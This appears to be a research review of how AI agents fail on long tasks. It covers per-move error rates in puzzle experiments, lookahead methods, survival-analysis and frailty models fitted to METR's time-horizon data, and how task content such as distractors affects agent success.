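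## Puzzle experiments in which a few steps cause most errors

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé) measured the error rate of each move in two puzzles. Errors were spread thinly across the moves of one puzzle but concentrated in a few moves of the other.

### Even errors in one puzzle, uneven errors in the other

The first puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, which takes $2^n - 1$ moves with $n$ disks. In the second, Checkers Jumping, $n$ red checkers stand at the left of a row and $n$ blue ones at the right, with one empty cell between them. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left. A checker can slide into the empty cell if it is next to it, or jump into it over one checker of the other colour. Swapping the two colours takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. Hanoi with 12 disks takes 4,095 moves, and Checkers Jumping with 13 checkers of each colour takes 195.

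The prompt gives the winning strategy for both puzzles. For Hanoi, the model should alternate between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed order and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. For Checkers, the prompt lists three arrangements that lead to a dead end, and any legal move that avoids them is correct. As in MAKER, the model sees one position per call and must give the next move and the resulting position.

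OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, made at most two errors in 25 samples (8%) on every move of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks. A uniform error rate of 0.5% could produce this result, since only about one of the 4,095 moves in the 12-disk puzzle would then be expected to have three or more errors. A move that failed half the time would almost certainly have had more than two errors.

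In the Checkers puzzle, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few. On one of the worst moves of the size-13 version, 34 of 50 answers were wrong. The model would be as likely to fail that move as to fail at least one of the other 194 if each of those had an error rate of about 0.6%.

In the checkers puzzle, o4-mini usually chose the right move. Pushkin and Abbé tested it on choosing moves, on carrying out given moves, and on doing both, with 32 votes per move in each test. Its accuracy on doing both was close to its accuracy on carrying out moves alone, so the main limit was writing down the new board. On another of the worst moves, all 50 answers correctly chose to slide a red checker one cell to the right, but 33 gave the wrong board. Typically, when a red checker joined a long block of other red checkers, o4-mini miscounted them and left one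 out. In Hanoi, by contrast, most errors came from choosing the wrong move.

How hard such a step is depends heavily on the scaffold. A board with a missing checker has too few cells, so a simple count would reveal the error. An agent that could run a short program to update the board would probably not find the move hard.

### Why more votes do not help

On the move with 34 wrong answers, the model was right only 32% of the time, and all 34 wrong answers gave the same board. MAKER's voting rule would therefore lower accuracy on this move, to 9% with a required lead of three votes and to 0.2% with a lead of eight.

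Giving the model only the current position keeps past mistakes out of its context, but it also prevents the model from recovering from them. If one call returns a board with a missing checker, the next call receives only that board and has no earlier one to compare it with, so the evidence of the mistake is hidden. The rules of Checkers make recovery even harder, because a checker can never move back.

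### Looking ahead from earlier positions

LEAD stands for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose for such moves. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the current step several times. If all the answers agree, LEAD accepts them and goes on.
2. If they disagree, the model predicts up to eight moves ahead from each of several recent positions. Many of these predictions pass through the step in question, so each of them includes an answer to it.
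3. LEAD takes a vote over these answers, and the first to lead by three wins.

A hard move can become much easier when the model starts a few moves earlier. In the size-15 puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started just before that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. Once its first predicted move was right, the later ones nearly always were too. A short run of correct moves seems to have helped the model, the reverse of the self-conditioning on errors that Sinha and colleagues found.

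Looking ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy because it complicates the easy moves, so it makes sense to use it only where the answers disagree. But this rule cannot catch an error that all the answers share. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, eight samples will all give that answer about two-thirds of the time, and LEAD will accept it without looking ahead.

The table shows how often each method completed Checkers Jumping. "Voting" means isolated moves with a required lead of three votes.

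| Checkers of each colour | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 143 | 168 | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 |
| o4-mini, one answer per move | 14% | 0% | 0% | | | |
| o4-mini, voting | 76% | 16% | 0% | | | |
| o4-mini, LEAD | 100% | 52% | 80% | | | |
| GPT-5.2, one answer per move | | | 0% | 36% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2, voting | | | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2, LEAD | | | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |

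A constant error rate per move does not easily explain GPT-5.2's results. With a constant rate, 36% success on 224 moves would imply 31% on 255 moves and 27% on 288, but the actual figures were 0% and 4%. With voting, the model completed the 288-move puzzle almost every time but never completed the shorter 255-move puzzle. It did badly at both odd sizes and well at both even ones, although four sizes are too few to establish a pattern.

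Voting also distinguishes failures caused by occasional slips from failures caused by hard moves. With one answer per move, GPT-5.2 almost always failed at both size 15 and size 16. Voting eliminated nearly all the failures at size 16, so those came from moves the model usually gets right. It eliminated none at size 15. If the only hard move had been one the model gets right half the time, about half of the voting runs would still have succeeded, so the size-15 puzzle probably contains several hard moves.

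### Different models find different moves hard

In the size-13 puzzle, two of o4-mini's worst moves were moves 150 and 168, near the end. GPT-5.2's worst included moves 16 and 17, near the start, where it tended to add an extra blue checker to a long block of blue ones.

To compare models more generally, Pushkin and Abbé calculated what share of each model's errors fell on each move of this puzzle. They then calculated the total variation distance between each pair of models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. The distance is 0 if the two models' errors have the same distribution and 1 if they never fall on the same move. The distance between any two models was larger than the distance between separate batches of runs from the same model.

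Which moves are hard therefore depends on the model, so a table of error probabilities like THERP's would need separate entries for each model. Both models, however, lost count in long blocks of identical checkers, much as models in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* did worse on strings that repeated a short pattern. Knowing the task can suggest which kinds of step are risky, but learning which of them a model will fail requires testing that model.

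Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models for this reason. If no move were hard for more than one of three models, at least two would usually be right at every move, so a majority vote could succeed where repeated samples from one model would fail. In practice, the models' hard moves may overlap, especially if all three struggle with long blocks.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Both puzzles featured in an earlier controversy. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on them and on two others, Blocks World and River Crossing. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The models had to give the whole solution in one answer, usually within 64,000 tokens,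 and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

The number of moves did not determine where a model failed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. According to the essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Shojaee and colleagues attributed this to a lack of River Crossing examples on the internet. The essay criticises their paper for passing over more mundane explanations of its results.

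*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) offered two such explanations. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, as it did in these tests, so the models scored zero on unsolvable puzzles. Large Hanoi puzzles also require very long answers. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 take more than the limit.

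The second explanation is weaker than it first seemed. Most models failed with fewer than nine disks, and even nine would need only about 5,000 tokens for the list of moves. In a revised version, Lawsen acknowledges that this is far below the limit and argues instead that models cut their answers short before reaching it. One model in another person's replication wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small. Those programs show that the models could express the method in code, but not that they could have carried out all 32,767 moves themselves.

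Neither explanation covers River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable and needs only a short answer, so the difference between the puzzles still needs explaining. Lawsen argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty because each Hanoi move takes almost no thought, while Blocks World requires a search among many options. That would make the hard steps the ones with difficult decisions. But o4-mini's worst Checkers moves required no search, and it usually chose the right move before writing down the wrong board. The *LEAD* experiments also avoid the objection about length, since each answer contains a single move.

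### Early choices that look good

In other tasks, the decision is the hard part. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* tests this on questions that an agent answers by following links between facts in a database. A typical question takes up to four links. The part of the database that the agent can access always contains at least one route to the answer, so it can't fail for lack of information.

The paper compares four ways of choosing a link. The simplest takes whichever link scores best at the current step. Beam search uses the same scores to keep the eight best partial routes. Lookahead simulates two steps ahead before each choice. FLARE, the paper's own method, simulates many possible futures up to three steps ahead, takes one step, and then plans again. A "trap" is a first link that scores well but puts the answer much further away or out of reach. The first error is the step where the agent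 leaves every shortest route, and the agent recovers if it still reaches the answer.

| | Best-scoring link | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovers after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Agents that chose the best-scoring link or used beam search rarely recovered when their first error came early. Agents that used lookahead sometimes recovered wherever they made their first error, so their higher recovery rate is not just a result of making errors later.

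An average first error at step 1.6 is weak evidence that the first step is especially hard, because the tasks are short. On a three-link route with a constant 40% chance of error at each link, the average first error would come at about step 1.7. The trap rate is also high partly because the researchers chose as traps the links that score well at the first step. An intervention gives better evidence that the first choice largely decided the outcome on these questions. When the researchers forced a correct first choice, all the strategies they compared performed about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed.

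Beam search has the same limitation as voting in Checkers. It considers more options but ranks them by the same misleading scores, and it took traps more often than the simplest method. Lookahead helps in both settings because it adds different information. In *LEAD*, the model predicts future boards itself and may get them wrong, while the lookahead in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* uses a simulator that follows the environment's actual rules. Most agents that work on real software or websites have no such simulator.

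Looking a fixed number of steps ahead can't remove every trap either. The paper proves this by constructing a task in which the reward for each choice comes one step further ahead than the agent looks. An agent that looks $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps can miss as many as $\lfloor (H-1)/(k+1) \rfloor$ rewards, which is four when $k = 2$ and $H = 13$.

The researchers also tried FLARE on ALFWorld, the household simulation, where some plausible actions make the goal impossible to reach. FLARE raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o-mini from 61.3% to 77.8% and delayed the first irreversible error. In the database task, the researchers read 50 failed runs for each method and dataset. The simpler methods mostly failed because of short-sighted early choices, while FLARE's remaining failures came mainly from going in circles or stopping too soon.

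## What curves of success against task length can and cannot show

Researchers can check every move in a puzzle, but benchmarks of realistic work usually record only whether a run succeeded. Several researchers have therefore tried to use the curve of success against task length to infer how agents fail during a run. Most of them used METR's data, and they disagree about whether an agent's hazard, meaning its risk of failing at a given point if it has not already failed, stays constant, falls or rises during a task.

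### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant hazard, or risk of failure, for each minute a task would take a human. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, would then work like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and reach 99% only on tasks shorter than 52 seconds.

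Ord asked for a formal statistical comparison of this curve with METR's. He noticed that people's results did not follow the exponential. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. With a half-life of 90 minutes, they would complete only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives.) He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the results combine people of different ability.

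Hamilton (2026) made the formal comparison in January 2026, using the Weibull curve from survival analysis:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}} .$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $\kappa$ sets the shape. The hazard is proportional to $t^{\kappa-1}$, so it is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls with $t$ if $\kappa < 1$, and rises if $\kappa > 1$. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what such values imply for agents or people with the same 50% horizon.

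| Task length | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 0.6$ | $\kappa = 0.37$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With $\kappa = 0.37$, people would complete 22% of 12-hour tasks, which agrees with what Ord read off METR's chart.

Hamilton concluded that models become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and that this effect is stronger in people. He cautioned that length and difficulty are so closely linked in METR's data that any claim about long tasks is also one about difficult tasks. He also noted that the Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's logistic curve. Each fitted better for seven models, and a combined test slightly favoured the logistic.

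In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because the Weibull curve's extra parameter, $\kappa$, was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He warned that the choice of curve still greatly affects estimates at high reliability. The Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, and the data are not enough to tell which is right.

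The two curves agree about the hazard, since a logistic curve also has a falling hazard whenever its slope $\beta$ is 1 or less. At the 50% horizon, it is as steep as a Weibull curve with $\kappa = \beta/(2\ln 2) \approx 0.72\beta$. Hilton's average slope of 0.86 for AI models therefore corresponds to a $\kappa$ of 0.62, and his slope of 0.56 for people to 0.40. Hamilton's values of $\kappa$ are largely the slopes of METR's curves expressed on a different scale.

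### What else can flatten the curve

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry tested eleven alternatives to the standard curve by how well each predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic predicted about equally well. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. This is a reason not to read much into $\kappa$ for any single model.

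A few failures on very easy tasks have a large effect on the slope. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks far shorter than an agent's horizon, but agents occasionally fail them, which makes the fitted curve shallower. Barry changed the data so that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

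A shallow curve could therefore come partly from a small chance of failing any task, however short. If an agent hands in 0.5% of its answers in the wrong format, regardless of task length, those failures add more to the hazard per minute on short tasks than on long ones. The hazard per minute then seems to fall as tasks get longer, even if the rest of the work carries a constant risk per minute.

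Errors in the human times flatten the curve too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts lie within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR relied on researchers' estimates instead, he put 80% of them within a factor of four. His rough correction for this noise lowered the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though he could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

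### Frailty

Even with perfect measurements, the hazard of the curve can fall because tasks differ, as it did in the mixture of easy and difficult tasks. Demographers call such hidden differences frailty. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) calculated life tables for populations whose members differ in their chances of a long life. They concluded that standard methods underestimate how fast individuals age, because the frailest people tend to die first.

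For agents, frailty belongs to the task. Suppose that a task with frailty $z$ has a constant hazard $z\mu$, where $\mu$ is the hazard of an average task. An agent completes a task of length $t$ with probability $e^{-z\mu t}$. Suppose also that frailty follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance $\gamma$, and write $a = 1/\gamma$. The success rate over all tasks of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-z\mu t}\, \frac{a^a}{\Gamma(a)}\, z^{a-1} e^{-az}\, dz = \left(\frac{a}{a+\mu t}\right)^{a} = (1+\gamma\mu t)^{-1/\gamma} .$$

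The hazard of this curve is the rate at which its logarithm falls:

$$-\frac{d \ln S}{dt} = \frac{\mu}{1+\gamma\mu t} .$$

It starts at $\mu$ and declines towards zero, even though each task's own hazard stays constant. Vaupel and Missov (2014) list these formulas in *Unobserved population heterogeneity* and credit them to the 1979 paper.

The table uses an average hazard of 1% per minute and a variance of 1.

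| Task length | Success rate | Average frailty of the tasks in surviving runs | Hazard of the curve, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 1 | 1% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 300 minutes | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25% |
| 900 minutes | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1% |

With a variance of 1, the curve becomes $1/(1+\mu t)$, which is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1. At its midpoint it is as steep as a Weibull curve with $\kappa = 0.72$. Fitting Hamilton's model to this imaginary agent would give a falling hazard, with $\kappa$ in the range Hamilton reports for the best real agents.

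Frailty can even hide a rising hazard. Vaupel and Missov show that the rate of change of the average hazard equals the average rate of change of the individual hazards minus the variance of those hazards. If tasks differ enough, the average hazard falls even though the hazard rises within every task.

Vaupel and Yashin warn that mistaking a population's pattern for an individual's can lead to bad policy. If an agent's hazard fell as each task went on, a reviewer with limited time should focus on the early part of every run. If the hazard is instead constant within each task but differs between tasks, a minute of review is as useful late in a task as early on, and the reviewer should focus on the difficult tasks. Ord's 2026 essay does not revisit his earlier footnote about mixtures of tasks.

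### Why one curve cannot reveal the hazard within a task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how much a single curve reveals if tasks differ in frailty. In the main model, an agent completes a task of length $t$ and frailty $Z$ with probability

$$p = e^{-Z (t/s)^k} ,$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ plays the part of Hamilton's $\kappa$, but within a single task. Frailty can have any distribution, as long as it is the same for short and long tasks.

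Zhao proves that a logistic curve with slope $\beta$ can come from tasks whose hazard has any shape $k$ of at least $\beta$, but not from tasks with a smaller $k$, because averaging over easy and difficult tasks can flatten a curve but never steepen it. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 could therefore come from tasks whose hazard falls ($k = 0.8$), stays constant ($k = 1$) or rises ($k = 2$), each with its own distribution of frailty. For the same reason, a Weibull fit with $\kappa = 0.6$ shows only that $k$ is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty that all had constant hazards, the Weibull fit gave a $\kappa$ of 0.53.

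A logistic curve has a slope of 1 or less exactly when its 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon. The hazard could then be falling, constant or rising, except that a slope of exactly 1 rules out a falling hazard. If the 80% horizon is longer than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve alone implies a rising hazard, provided the model is right. METR's 80% and 50% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of almost exactly a quarter.

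Zhao can call any of this a hazard within a task only by also assuming that a task which takes a human $t$ minutes behaves like the first $t$ minutes of a longer one. METR's data can't be used to test this assumption, because each task has only one length. The assumption is also hard to believe for METR's tasks, because the shortest are single choices that take about a second, which are unlike the first second of the software projects that make up the longest.

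### Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that assumption. Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. They modeled the relationship between difficulty and the time humans take with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes.

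With a constant hazard, an agent that completes 80% of two-minute tasks would complete only about 4% of 30-minute tasks ($0.8^{15}$). But if the two kinds of task are about equally difficult, the agent should do nearly as well on the longer ones. Between two and 30 minutes, the chances to fail do not increase in proportion to the time a human needs. A curve that covers this range will therefore show a falling hazard because of the tasks METR happened to collect, regardless of how the hazard changes during a run.

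Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curves predicted held-out results better than a logistic baseline on all twelve measures they used. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the improvement for most individual models was too small to be certain.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and this matters more for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon. Zhao describes an analysis of METR's data in which Jonas Moss let each task be harder or easier than expected for its length. An 80% horizon can then mean either the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it does so on a task picked at random. For example, an agent might succeed 99% of the time on an easy one-hour task, 80% on a typical one and 20% on a difficult one. Its average over the three is 66%, so the tasks must be shorter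 for the average to reach 80%. In Moss's model, the two horizons differed by about a factor of ten.

METR's researchers replied that their published figure is closer to the horizon for a random task. They fit the curve to all runs on all tasks, so difficult tasks lower the curve even though the model has no term for them. This seems right. Part of the spread in difficulty may also come from errors in the human times, because a task whose recorded time is too short looks unusually difficult for its length. Barry estimated that correcting these errors would raise METR's 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, and some of his alternative curves doubled them. METR's own analysis therefore suggests its 80% horizons are too short.

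### What repeated runs add

To measure how consistently agents fail the same tasks, Nguyen and Fithian counted how often an agent's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed. This happened in 83% of the sets of runs. If success depended only on the task's length and the agent's fitted curve, it would have happened in about 60%, because many tasks are far too easy or far too difficult for a given agent.

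The difference is large. If success and failure were equally likely, eight independent runs would all succeed or all fail less than 1% of the time. Much of the uncertainty in METR's curve is therefore about which task the agent faces, and the outcome is often settled once the task is fixed. Nguyen and Fithian also allow runs of one model on one task to agree more than the model's overall ability and the task's overall difficulty would predict. This extra agreement would arise if different tasks were hard for different models, much as different moves were in *LEAD*.

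Zhao uses this agreement to estimate $k$. If two runs of a task are independent, both succeed with probability

$$p^2 = e^{-2Z (t/s)^k} = e^{-Z (2^{1/k}\, t/s)^k} .$$

The right-hand side is the chance that one run succeeds on a task with the same frailty and $2^{1/k}$ times the length. The equality holds for every $Z$, so it also holds for the average over all tasks. On a base-2 logarithmic scale of length, the curve for two runs is the single-run curve shifted sideways by $1/k$. The table shows how this shift distinguishes hazards that produce the same single-run curve, here a logistic with a slope of 0.8.

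| Hazard within a task | Two runs match one run on a task this many times as long | Both runs succeed at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Falling ($k = 0.8$) | 2.4 | 33% |
| Constant ($k = 1$) | 2 | 36% |
| Rising ($k = 2$) | 1.4 | 43% |
| Every task always or never solved ($k \to \infty$) | 1 | 50% |

The direction of the result does not depend on the Weibull form. If the average hazard since the start of a task never rises as the task goes on, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task at least twice as long.

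### Zhao's results for METR's agents

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases of individual runs, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

A 95% interval for $1/k$ entirely above 1 would have indicated a falling hazard, but no model had one. Zhao rightly treats this as a lack of evidence for a falling hazard, not as evidence against one, because many of the intervals include 1.

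The stronger result is for models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Runs launched together might agree because they share a technical fault, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches, where gaps of more than an hour separated the batches. For all five such models in TH1.0, the interval for $1/k$ from these pairs lay entirely below 1. The table converts the estimates into task lengths. A constant hazard would give 100% in every row.

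| Model (TH1.0) | Two runs both succeed as often as one run on a task longer by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 30% | 15% to 70% |
| o3 | 31% | 13% to 70% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 9% to 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 12% to 73% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18% | 2% to 52% |

These figures agree with METR's description of GPT-5, which always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If it solved each of the remaining tasks in half of its runs, two runs would both succeed on about 42% of all the tasks near its horizon. Zhao's estimates for GPT-5 imply 44%.

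Zhao also mentions an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who compared the 50% horizon for one run with the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time. Averaged over models, the four-run horizon was about 2.3 times shorter in TH1.0 and 2.4 times shorter in TH1.1. A constant hazard within tasks would make it four times shorter. This analysis uses the same data, but with four runs instead of two.

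The results for TH1.1 are less firm. With all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1. Only five had enough runs in different batches for the stricter comparison, and three of those had intervals below 1. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten had an interval below 1. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all the models Zhao could include, the median of $1/k$ was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with only timed tasks and 0.98 with only tasks whose length was an expert's estimate. Zhao says errors in the human times or a different mix of tasks could be the cause, but cannot say which.

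Even the TH1.0 result depends on several assumptions. The runs in different batches must be independent, the single-run curve must be logistic, and the spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks. If METR chose which tasks to run more often partly by difficulty, it must have done so in the same way at every length. Most importantly, long tasks must behave like shorter tasks that go on for longer. The data are not enough to verify any of these assumptions, and the intervals are not adjusted for the number of models tested. Random errors in the human times would push $1/k$ upwards, making a rising hazard harder to find.

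The work is also a single-author preprint. The author states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text, and reports personally checking the proofs and results. Readers can confirm the central formula in two lines, but the intervals depend on a long chain of code and choices, so they deserve more caution until other statisticians reproduce them.

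### What agreement between runs leaves open

If long tasks are shorter ones continued, a $k$ above 1 means that the hazard rises as an agent works. That would fit Hou and colleagues' finding that success on repetitive problems fell faster than exponentially. Without that assumption, the same result could mean that difficulty grows faster than human time across different tasks. A ten-hour project may contain trickier work per minute than a one-hour job. Zhao accepts both readings and says that METR's data are not enough to decide between them.

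Hard steps at scattered places would also produce the result, with no rise in the hazard at all. Suppose that longer tasks contain proportionally more hard steps, and that the agent passes each one with probability $p$. A hard step stops a share $1-p$ of single runs. It stops at least one run in a share $1-p^2$ of pairs. The ratio of these shares is

$$\frac{1-p^2}{1-p} = 1+p ,$$

so two runs both succeed as often as one run on a task $1+p$ times as long. This remains true if some tasks contain hard steps at a higher rate than others. If the steps vary, $p$ is the agent's average chance of passing the steps at which its runs fail. The factor ranges from 1 for impossible steps to almost 2 for slips. Scattered hard steps violate Zhao's assumption about the spread of difficulty, because a long task averages over more of them than a short one, but the curves look the same as with a rising hazard.

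On this reading, the TH1.0 table gives $p$ directly. The five models would have failed mostly at steps they had only an 18% to 35% chance of passing, not through rare slips. The estimates are hard to reconcile with slips that are equally likely at every step, even if some tasks are riskier than others throughout. Slips could still explain them if they became more frequent as a task went on, or if longer tasks involved riskier work. Repeated runs cannot distinguish these possibilities from hard steps, because they show only that an agent tends to fail the same tasks again.

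Zhao proposes an experiment that could help. Agents would attempt the same task many times at several lengths, with each version forming the opening part of the next. If the hazard rises as the task goes on, the rise would then appear within a single task.

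## Task properties other than length that predict failure

The agents METR tested tend to fail the same tasks run after run, so chance alone doesn't explain the failures. The cause could be the tasks' length or something they contain, such as a decision that depends on hidden information. If a few hard steps cause most failures, agents should often fail short tasks that have a hard step and mostly complete long tasks that don't.

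### Why length and difficulty are hard to separate

Longer tasks can contain more hard parts, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. Measuring length by human working time makes them even harder to separate, because people also slow down at hard parts. A two-hour task may be entirely routine work, or it may be ten minutes of routine work and one puzzle that takes the rest of the time.

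The number of steps an agent takes is not a reliable measure of the task, because it partly depends on how the run went. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 1,800 tasks on simulated websites. The small model UI-TARS averaged 35 steps and succeeded 37% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 14 steps on the same tasks and succeeded 85% of the time. Failure can also make a run shorter. Fara, another small model, averaged 19 steps and succeeded 36% of the time, partly because it tended to commit to an answer early.

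The scaffold also affects how many steps a task takes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 desktop tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several programs. When Claude Opus 4.8 could make only one tool call per step, it took 190 steps per task and completed 18.5% of tasks. When it could make several, it took 103 steps per task and completed 20.6%.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) found that the median failed attempt at a maths problem used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Harder problems probably explain some of that gap, since models fail them more often and need more tokens even when they solve them.

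### Short tasks that agents find hard

*OSWORLD 2.0* classifies a task as hard for agents if five models earned less than 0.3 of the available credit on average, and as easy if they earned more than 0.7. Of the tasks that annotators estimated would take a skilled person under 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard for agents and only 11.1% were easy. A person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, for example, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be.

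These percentages probably come from very few tasks. Together with the shares for longer tasks, they are consistent with a split of 9 short, 61 medium and 38 long tasks, in which case 44.4% would be four of the nine short tasks.

The share of tasks that were hard for agents also rose with length, to 57.4% of those that take people between 30 minutes and two hours and 76.3% of longer ones. A short time horizon for desktop work could explain much of the contrast that *OSWORLD 2.0* draws between its results on short tasks and METR's finding that success depends mainly on how long a task takes people. An agent with a 50% time horizon of ten minutes would complete 22% of 35-minute tasks and 6% of 150-minute tasks, assuming METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10% of those between 137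 and 163 minutes. None of the plotted models completed a task longer than 163 minutes.

Differences between models are better evidence that a task's content matters. On tasks that require visual precision, GPT-5.5 earned 51.2% of the credit and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9%. On tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user something, GPT-5.5 earned 43.1% and Opus 4.7 earned 52.0%, though there were only six of these. Task length can't explain why a different model led on each kind of task, because each task is the same length for both models.

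### Distractors and longer solutions

Chung and colleagues could control the content of their tasks because they generated the websites. An agent might have to find one email among several from the same sender, or a product with a two-year warranty among similar ones. They planted distractors, items that match the target in the list of results and differ from it only on their own pages. They also worked out a shortest solution for each task, measured in meaningful actions such as searching or opening an item.

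The table shows how often each agent found the right item, whether or not it then completed the task.

| | 1 distractor | 3 distractors | 1-step solution | 4 steps | 7 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 96% | 94% | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 84% | 94% | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 51% | 45% |
| Fara | 64% | 33% | 43% | 58% | 41% | 41% |
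| UI-TARS | 54% | 37% | 50% | 63% | 41% | 38% |
| GUI-Owl | 44% | 32% | 50% | 65% | 28% | 35% |

Whether the number of distractors or the number of steps better predicts failure depends on the agent. Adding two distractors lowered Fara's success rate by 31 percentage points, while its success rate on ten-step tasks was less than two points below its rate on one-step tasks. For GPT-5.4, the corresponding drops were 10 and 21 points.

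All six agents did better on nine-step tasks than on eight-step or ten-step ones, which suggests that the nine-step tasks happened to be of an easier kind.

The number of distractors and the length of the solution are not independent, however. When a task calls for comparing items, the shortest solution opens up to two distractors before the target, and each adds two steps. In one email task, this raises the count from three steps to seven. (Even that count is unreliable, since UI-TARS solved the task in three actions by searching for a word in the target email.)

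All six agents did worse with three distractors than with two, by 0.5 to 14 points, even though the third doesn't lengthen the solution, which never opens more than two. This is the study's best evidence that task content affects performance independently of length, although the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways.

Some extra actions seem to do no harm. Five of the six agents found the right item more often on tasks whose solution included searching or filtering than on tasks they could solve from the list alone. They did much worse when they had to open individual items and compare details. Qwen3.5's success rate was 90% on the searching and filtering tasks and 59% on those that required comparing details.

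### Looking for other properties in METR's tasks

Another way to separate the effects of content and length is to find the tasks on which agents do better or worse than length predicts, and look for what those tasks have in common. One analysis did this for METR's longer software tasks, using two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2) and two from Anthropic (versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Claude Opus). For each task, the analyst compared the models' success rates with the rates predicted by their fitted curves of success against task length.

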